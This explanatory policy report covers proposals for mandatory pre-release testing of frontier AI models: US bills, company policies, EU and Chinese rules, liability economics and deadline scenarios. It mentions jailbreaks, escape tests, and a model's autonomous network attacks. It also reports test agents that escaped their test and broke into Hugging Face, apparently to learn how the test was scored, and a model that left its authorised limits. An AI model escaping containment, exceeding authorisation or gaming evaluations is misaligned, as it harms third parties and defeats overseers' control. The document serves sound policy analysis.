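# Mandatory safety testing of AI models before release: who would run it, what it would cost, and when it would amount to a ban

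## What mandatory testing before release means

Mandatory pre-release testing means that a new AI model must be tested for dangerous capabilities before its developer offers it to the public. Several governments and legislators have proposed it. The proposals differ over who does the testing (the developer, a private auditor or a government body) and over the consequence of a bad result, which ranges from a line in a published report to a ban on release. They apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in 2023. Most other AI software, including recommender systems and spam filters, is not covered.

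*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early and detailed case for mandatory testing, gives four examples of the severe dangers at issue: a model might enable a non-expert to make new biological or chemical weapons, produce disinformation tailored to each reader, cause catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, or evade human control. It defines frontier models as those that *could* have such capabilities. Nobody knows whether a new model has them until someone tests it, so a testing rule has to cover models that are only suspected of having them.

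### From training to general release

A developer first trains the model on a very large amount of text and computer code. The model practices predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training process slightly adjusts the numbers inside it after each error. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to decline some of them. At this point the model works, but perhaps no one outside the company has seen it.

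Internal use usually comes next, when employees work with the model and hired testers probe it for faults. This stage can be long. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US senators in May 2023 that the company had spent well over six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. Some developers then give limited access to a chosen group. Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS. At general release, anyone can use the model through a chatbot, through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software call the model) or by downloading it.

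The model's abilities can keep growing after that. Customers fine-tune it, or train it a little further on their own data. Others connect it to search engines and calculators, or find better ways to phrase a request. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that users had greatly improved language models' answers just by asking for step-by-step reasoning.

A legislator could require the test at any of these points. The obvious one is just before general release, but Anderljung and colleagues argued for oversight during development as well. Thieves can steal a model before its release, small trials and internal use blur the line between development and deployment, and a company may keep a model to itself and sell only what the model helps to produce. Some company policies already provide for testing during development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation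 that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' published policies and found that nine set out when the company runs its tests, usually during training, before deployment and after it.

Early testing has its own drawback, since it measures an unfinished product. Some weaknesses also appear only in use. Altman defended gradual release before the Senate by arguing that people learn a system's limits through contact with it while it is still weak. A rule that forbade all outside access until the test was complete would prevent developers from gathering that evidence. If the rule exempted limited access, however, the model could spread beyond the approved users. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, and within a week users had posted copies on several websites in breach of Meta's terms.

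Drafters must also decide when an altered model counts as a new one. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, covers significant changes to a model already in use, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure of training effort that also counts gains in efficiency) or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements. A law that required one test per model, without such a trigger, would miss much of the change after release.

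### Weights, FLOP, evaluations and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They scale the signals between the network's artificial neurons, and so determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. In March 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 training LLaMA further on sample answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Their version fell short of ChatGPT, and they took it offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the instructions for rebuilding it stayed public.

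An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users reach a closed model, such as GPT-4, only through the servers of its developer or a partner, so the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model after release. Nobody can recall weights that strangers have copied, so the test before release is the last one that can keep strangers from getting an open-weight model. Nvidia released the weights of StyleGAN, a generator of realistic human faces, in February 2019, and later that year investigators found fake social media accounts that used its pictures. StyleGAN was far too narrow to count as a frontier model, but a frontier model's weights couldn't be recalled either.

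Laws usually measure a model's size by its training FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations *per second* and measures a chip's speed.) Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as a figure that perhaps exceeded the training of every model up to mid-2023. A single chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running without a break would need a little under four months. The measure is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for ability, since better data or a cleverer method can give a smaller model the same abilities.

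An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built one with the biosecurity group SecureBio, using harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Under the policy that METR quotes, xAI's pass mark for release is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. The same policy sets a pass mark for honesty, which is a rate of dishonest answers below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. xAI chose both numbers itself, and the gap between them gives some idea of how much depends on who sets them.

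Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters on its input and output. GPT-4, for example, refuses to produce content that encourages self-harm. Users regularly find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get round such measures. Evaluators have to keep capability and safeguards apart. A model can score well on xAI's biology test, for instance, either because it lacks the dangerous knowledge or because it declines to share it. To find out which, testers need a version with the refusals removed. OpenAI's policy calls for something close to that in the company's own capability tests. The agreements that three developers signed with the US government in May 2026 allow them to hand over models with reduced or absent safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security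 testing*.

### The ladder of obligations

Most of the large developers have already accepted the principle of testing first. Of the twelve policies that METR compared, nine contain conditions under which the company would hold back a release, and eight contain conditions under which it would halt development. All twelve also provide for their own revision, so each company can rewrite its promise. A legal mandate would take some of that discretion away. How much depends on which of five kinds of obligation the law imposes, from the lightest to the heaviest:

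1. Voluntary testing. The developer decides whether to admit a tester and may release the model whatever the result.
2. A duty to test and report. The developer must run tests and disclose the results, and still decides alone about release.
3. Outside review without a veto. Someone independent of the developer must examine the model or the developer's own tests, but the developer may go ahead against the reviewer's advice.
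4. Review with a veto. The reviewer can block the release. If the reviewer raises no objection, the developer may proceed.
5. A licence. Release is unlawful until an authority grants permission, and the authority can later take the permission back.

American states have so far adopted only the weaker kinds of requirement. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk but leaves outside evaluation optional, while Illinois's S.B. 315 makes outside evaluation mandatory, according to CSIS. Under a veto, a bad result can stop a model's release, not just damage the company's reputation. If the reviewer does nothing, the developer can release the model under a simple veto but not under a licence, so an understaffed licensing agency can hold back a model in which nobody has found a fault.

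Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one, and noted that either could cover the company or the activity. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before a training run begins, so it would apply even to models the developer never meant to release.

### Where the idea came from

The proposal reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Altman, the AI researcher Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them for two or three reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before deployment. One test, for instance, would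 check whether the model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. His third request was for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. Marcus asked for a review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and for a monitoring agency that could recall products already on the market.

Montgomery disagreed. IBM wanted rules for particular high-risk uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

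When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a large field, Altman answered that he meant it for AI approaching artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do at the time. Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

Anderljung and colleagues were similarly cautious two months later. Their white paper had 24 contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to its authorship note not all of them endorsed every claim. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, that safeguards fail against determined users, and that capabilities spread quickly once a model is released, so self-regulation would probably not be enough. But they thought a licence was justified only for the riskiest activities, where lighter rules looked inadequate,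 and said that requiring one for the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger warranted. They also feared that an agency without enough expertise would fall under the influence of the companies it supervised, and that regulation could strengthen the leading firms.

Governments first set up testing bodies without deciding whether to require licences. The United States founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and Britain created an institute of the same name. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release, but Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding.

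Both governments later removed the word "safety" from the names of their model-testing bodies, which are now the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick criticized regulation when the US body was renamed in June 2025, but its work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had renegotiated their own agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, but it still had no permanent legal standing.

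In December 2026 federal testing in the United States remains voluntary. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes an executive order that asks developers to submit advanced models for review but does not require it. Several bills would make testing compulsory, and the November elections have changed their prospects. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the next House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill, and may advance it without her Republican co-author. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for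 government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

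## Why test before release instead of punishing harm afterwards

Many products go on sale without any government test. If one injures someone, the victim can sue, and the risk of paying damages gives the maker a reason to be careful. The argument for treating frontier models differently has four premises: that a release could cause harm that the developer could never pay for or that nobody could undo, that developers left to themselves will test too little or release too soon, that lawsuits and disclosure rules will not correct this, and that release is the right moment for the government to step in. The argument needs all four, because someone who accepts the danger may still think that damages deal with it well enough, or that a rule tied to release comes too late.

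### Harm too large to pay for or undo

The strongest recent evidence of danger concerns cyberattacks. In spring 2026 UK AISI tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and UK AISI estimated that it would take people about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. A newer version of Mythos then finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and finished a second simulation, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. Another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May.

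These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders, the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, and the testers had given it access to the network at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results therefore show that the model is a useful tool for criminals, but whether it could cause a catastrophe is still a matter of judgement. The pace of improvement makes that judgement harder. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can reliably complete was doubling every 8 months. By February the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. Measurements for the longest tasks are rough, however, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

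The best experiment so far in biology is less alarming. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

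The trial does not show that AI had no effect. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though chance could explain the gap. It also got further through almost every stage of the work. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, after seeing the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warned against reading the result as a worst case.

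Anthropic (2026) reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results do not show that the risk is high. It also reported that laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the trials end.

Neither line of research measured harm on the scale that the premise describes. They support only the claim that nobody can confidently rule such harm out. Because nobody could recall a pathogen once it spread, that uncertainty may be reason enough to test models before release. It is a weaker justification for a rule that keeps models off the market until their developers prove them safe.

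### Whether developers would test and wait anyway

Large developers already test their models extensively, but it is unclear whether they would hold one back while a rival released its own. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 provides evidence both ways.

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer stops to add protections while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. An executive told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's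 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead and no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In the other, all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The promise does not apply in a close race against careless rivals, the case that most worries supporters of a mandate. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave the company credit for announcing the change in advance but argued that it had broken promises that others had relied on.

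The policy also comes close to endorsing a mandate by suggesting that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. A rule that bound every competitor would remove the disadvantage of waiting, at least among the companies it covered.

Yet developers have waited without being required to. In April Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that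 its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

So competition does not always force a release. Investors did not even punish the latest delay, although one day's share price is weak evidence and may have had other causes. But OpenAI's summer pause followed an accident, and each company decided for itself when to stop and what would let it resume. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, concluded from the Mythos decision that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives, and that a different chief executive might have chosen otherwise. The September accord between President Trump and the heads of six technology companies is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia,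 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) pointed out, so it leaves that discretion in place.

The companies that paused had already run the tests, so a law requiring tests would have changed little unless it also settled who decides what to do after a bad result.

### What lawsuits and disclosure can do

The standard comparison between suing afterwards and regulating beforehand comes from two papers by the economist Steven Shavell, published in journals in 1984. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability does well on the first when a company understands its product better than any official. It also costs less to run, because courts act only after an accident, whereas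 a regulator must check everyone.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the first three into mathematics. A firm spends *x* on care, and the more it spends, the lower the chance *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the lowest total of care and expected harm:

*x + p(x) × h*

The firm has assets *y*, and if it causes harm there is a chance *q* that someone sues. It cannot pay more than it has, so it minimises a different sum:

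*x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y)*

Whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the firm spends too little on care.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion, and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A test and the repairs that follow would cost $20 million and halve that chance. This is worthwhile for society, because it reduces expected harm by $50 million. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so the test reduces its own expected loss by just $5 million, and it has no financial reason to run it. If the developer has only an even chance of being sued over the harm, that reduction falls to $2.5 million. Even if a lawsuit were certain, the test would not pay for itself unless the developer had at least $40 billion to lose.

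Regulation has a defect of its own in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. He illustrated the trade-off with firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation is the only tool, the best rule makes every firm spend $86.12 on care. The results change with the firms' assets and the chance of a lawsuit:

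| Assets of each firm | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better tool if used alone | Best required spending if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, combining the two tools works better than using either alone, and the required spending can be lower because the more dangerous firms will do more than the minimum for fear of lawsuits. For AI, this suggests a modest compulsory test combined with liability. It also suggests that developers who pass the test should still be liable for damages, since otherwise they would lose that reason to do more than the test requires. Shavell noted that complying with safety rules does not generally protect a firm from liability.

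The argument that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause is weakest for the largest ones, since a company as rich as Google could pay damages that would destroy a start-up. It is strongest for small developers, for whom a costly test is also the heaviest burden. The damage from a pandemic, however, would exceed any developer's assets. Rich and poor developers alike may also escape lawsuits, because the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which AI model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one. Knowledge of the risks is split, because the developer knows its model best but a government may know more about weapons and the people trying to build them.

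Disclosure has a related weakness. A published safety report can influence a developer's customers and investors, but an attacker could use the model to lock the records of a hospital that was never a customer. Reports do help legislators and outside researchers notice problems, and they cost far less than a licensing system.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so testing the model cannot tell them apart, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred policies that make society more resilient, along with transparency and incident reporting, and warned that trying to confine AI to a few approved companies would concentrate power and create single points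 of failure. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), doubted that licensing was practical. An agency would need agreed standards for a safe model, and would also face the problems of scarce expertise and entrenched companies that Anderljung and colleagues had already raised. Rules for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, need less new expertise because existing agencies already know those fields.

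Resilience works well against some dangers and poorly against others. After its Mythos tests, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, which help against any attacker. Delaying a release gives organisations time to take these precautions. Society cannot build defences against a new pathogen as quickly. The case for stopping a release is therefore stronger in biology, if a model really does help attackers there, but the clearest evidence that models help attackers comes from computer security. People who give more weight to the severity of the harm will favour a mandate sooner than those who want the danger demonstrated first.

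### Whether release is the right moment

Release is a practical point at which to regulate AI models because a regulator can see it happen, while training and internal use take place out of sight. It is also when outsiders first get access to a model, so a rule that applies then is well placed to address misuse.

An accident in July 2026 showed the limits of such a rule, because it involved neither a release nor misuse by an outsider. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably caused it, according to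 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

A law that only required a test before release would not have prevented this accident, because it happened during a test. Such a law could even create more opportunities for accidents of this kind, at both developers and outside evaluators, by requiring more tests of dangerous skills. It would also need to set rules for how to isolate the model during tests, who watches it, and how to stop it. Some of the proposals before Congress in December 2026 would apply at the testing stage. According to AP, they include mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" that would let certain companies stop their systems after a breach.

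Internal use poses the same problem over a longer period, especially when the model has access to the company's computers. Anthropic's policy lists sabotage by AI systems inside major AI companies as a near-term concern, so the risk reports it requires every three to six months must cover internal models that add significant risk, whether or not the company plans to sell them. A law could do the same by tying the duty to a date or a level of capability instead of a launch.

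Even rules on release would not limit the speed of research. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic suggested in a roadmap of 19 October that rules against dangerous deployment may need a companion measure on the pace of development. If a company's unreleased models are helping to build their successors, a ban on selling them does not stop the work, and the next model to reach the regulator may be much more capable than the last one it tested.

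## What a test result does in law: advice, deadline, veto or licence

The legal force of a mandatory test depends on two rules. One sets the consequence of a bad result, and the other sets what happens when the reviewer gives no answer, perhaps because it is short of staff or the results are unclear. The American bills and company proposals of 2025 and 2026, none of which Congress has passed, combine these rules in very different ways.

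### Reviews that leave the decision to the developer

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes a compulsory test whose result would be only advisory. CAISI would evaluate the abilities and safeguards of the most capable models before public release. It could recommend changes but could neither approve nor block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. Khan's (2026) annotated version, which has the same title and carries the name of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reprints OpenAI's text with her comments on each provision.

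OpenAI proposed that Congress give CAISI a deadline, but did not say how long it should be. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This kind of rule is called deemed approval. Testing would become mandatory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and OpenAI did not say who should decide when that condition was met.

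OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. Under the deadline rule, if CAISI ran out of time, the developer could then sell the model to anyone except the federal government, unless some other evaluation counted.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a bill from July, would add a waiting period. The developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and its weights at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then share security guidance, which the developer could ignore. The bill doesn't let the NSA extend the 21 days, so the developer wouldn't have to delay the release if the NSA failed to respond.

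The bill's penalty clause is confusing. It fines a developer at least $100,000 a day for failing to give the NSA access in time, but it counts the days on which the model is available without the agency's guidance. The NSA has no deadline for giving that guidance, so a developer that was one week late could, on a literal reading, owe fines until the guidance arrived. After a warning, the developer would have seven days to avoid the penalty by both withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access.

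### Reviews that must come before release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply whatever it asked for, including weights and training data. A developer that deployed a covered model without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated would comply even if its model did badly. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days.

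Because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, it is unclear whether a developer could release a model while waiting for the result. The developer could argue that joining the programme was enough, and the department could answer that taking part includes completing the test. Few companies would want to risk $1 million a day to settle the question in court, so the bill could block a release without giving anyone an express veto.

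The American AI Security Act is closer to a veto. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned use. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

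Under the bill, the review would last 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government did not finish the review in time, the developer could release the model.

### Orders that stop a dangerous model

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), House bill H.R. 9925, requires no approval before release. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model, including the results of its own tests for catastrophic risk, before or when it deploys the model. Large developers must also register with the Commerce Department before they develop, deploy or operate such a model. The statement they file covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse it because of a test result, even though registration resembles a licence.

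The bill requires the very largest developers to hire a licensed private assessor. At least every six months, the assessor reports on whether the company keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill treats the risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any faults, and the assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on that explanation. This timetable applies whether or not a release is near. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

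The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison. Officials therefore have to issue an order to stop a release, then replace or renew that order to keep the model off the market.

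The drafting sets a lower standard for an order than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this means the risk must already exist but the disaster need not be close. A cautious Secretary could apply that definition to a model that any criminal might someday misuse, though a developer would argue that "imminent" must mean something more.

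Anthropic's position changed between June and October. On 10 June it published a framework modelled on aircraft certification. As Khan described it, the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests. In October the company was privately showing legislators a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which drew on Politico's reporting. The draft would require testing and periodic outside evaluation, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model.

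The draft bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of casualties or damage on the scale that the FRONTIER Act uses. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. But a model could fail a test without posing an imminent risk, so the bill seems to give the government less power than the framework did.

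### The rules in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act, unlike the American proposals, is already in force, and it requires developers to test models but not to get approval before releasing them. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by simulated attacks, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm across the EU, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Developers that signed the accompanying code of practice have promised to send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model by the time they release it, with a short grace period in some cases, but they don't have to wait for a reply before release.

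Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change them. The Commission has no routine power to block a model before launch.

China comes closest to requiring a licence, although its rules call the procedure a filing. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, requires providers of public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Older rules cited in the article let a provider file an algorithm up to ten working days after launching a service, and give officials 30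 working days to process the filing. In practice, the authorities expect providers of new public chatbots to complete the assessment and filing before launch, and a provider cannot treat a lack of response as approval.

The Chinese assessment has a different aim from the American bills. Much of it concerns what the service will say, including about politics, rather than whether the model could help build a weapon. The Measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. They show that a government can make many AI services wait for permission, but they provide little evidence about whether a review can detect catastrophic abilities.

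In the comparison below, a dash marks a point that the proposal, or the press account of it, leaves open.

| Law or proposal | Reviewer | Time limit | Effect of a bad result | Effect of silence | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | None | Report to developer, no pass mark | Unclear | At least $1 million a day | – |
| Warner bill | NSA | 21 days before release | Voluntary guidance | Release allowed | At least $100,000 a day | – |
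| Gottheimer-Lawler bill | NSA | 30 days, plus 30 | Developer must generally follow recommendations | Release allowed | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Private assessor, then Commerce Secretary | None before release | Possible emergency order | Release allowed | Up to $10 million a day for breaking an order | Hearing, then federal court |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private evaluator, then federal judge | None reported before release | Possible court order | Model stays available | – | – |
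| OpenAI's proposal | CAISI | Deadline for Congress to set | Published findings and advice | Release allowed | Amount left open | – |
| EU AI Act | Developer, then European Commission | None before release | Developer must reduce risk; Commission can require withdrawal | Release allowed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | EU Court of Justice |
| China's Interim Measures | Cyberspace Administration | 30 working days for the algorithm filing | Changes before launch | Launch waits, in practice | Warning, correction or suspension | Administrative review or court |

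### An ambiguous result on day 29

Suppose a developer submits a new model and plans to release it 30 days later. The tests find nothing alarming for four weeks, but on day 29 the model correctly answers 9 of 30 hard questions about one step in growing a virus. One biologist on the testing team thinks the answers would help a novice, while another finds most of them in published manuals.

Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could extend its review to day 60. That might still be too short to settle a disagreement among biologists, since the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues kept novices at work for eight weeks. If the biologists still disagreed on day 59, the NSA could let the deadline pass, and the developer could release the model. The NSA could instead recommend a precaution, such as a filter on detailed questions about viruses, which the developer would generally have to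 adopt. The deadline does not limit how much the NSA can ask for. An official who expects more blame for an epidemic than for an unnecessary filter will probably recommend the filter.

Under OpenAI's proposal, if Congress set a 30-day deadline, the developer could release the model on schedule whatever CAISI did. If CAISI reported an inconclusive result in time, the developer would have to publish it along with a response. If CAISI asked for another week and missed the deadline, there might be no finding to publish. The developer would be better off with a late report than an inconclusive one, giving it a reason to answer the testers' questions slowly. Congress could prevent this by extending the deadline to make up for any delay the developer caused.

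Under the FRONTIER Act, the model might already have been on sale for 29 days. If the developer's assessor had found the result, it would have to alert the Secretary only if it concluded that the risk was imminent, and the two biologists disagree, so they have not reached that conclusion. The Secretary could still issue a provisional order and use the following weeks for more tests. The argument over the published manuals would then matter legally, because the Act counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". If the Secretary could not make a firm finding within the 45 days, the order would lapse, and the Secretary could issue a second one only on materially different facts.

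So the same test result could delay a model's release by a month, add a paragraph to a public report, or lead to the temporary withdrawal of a model already in use.

### When the reviewer runs out of time

The case for deemed approval is that it prevents indefinite delay, in which no official has to defend a refusal and the developer has no decision to challenge. A deadline also lets a company plan a launch and gives the reviewer a reason to test for the most serious dangers first.

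The objection is that the review then binds developers only to the extent that the reviewer has the staff to carry it out. Khan made this objection in detail to OpenAI's proposal. She argued that such a deadline removes the last obstacle to release just when the agency is overloaded, which is the opposite of what a safety rule should do. She accepted that OpenAI's design avoids placing a single government censor between a company and the public. But it also removes the only power to block a release, and neither publicity nor liability can undo a catastrophe.

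When a reviewer has too few staff to test every model on time, the law determines whether the public bears the risk of unfinished reviews or developers bear the delay. Suppose a reviewer has two teams, each team needs 30 days to test a model, and five developers submit models on the same day. The teams finish two models after 30 days and four after 60. Under a 30-day deadline with deemed approval, three models are released without a completed review. With the extra 30 days in the American AI Security Act, one is. If no model may be released until a team has finished testing it, all five are reviewed, but the last waits 90 days.

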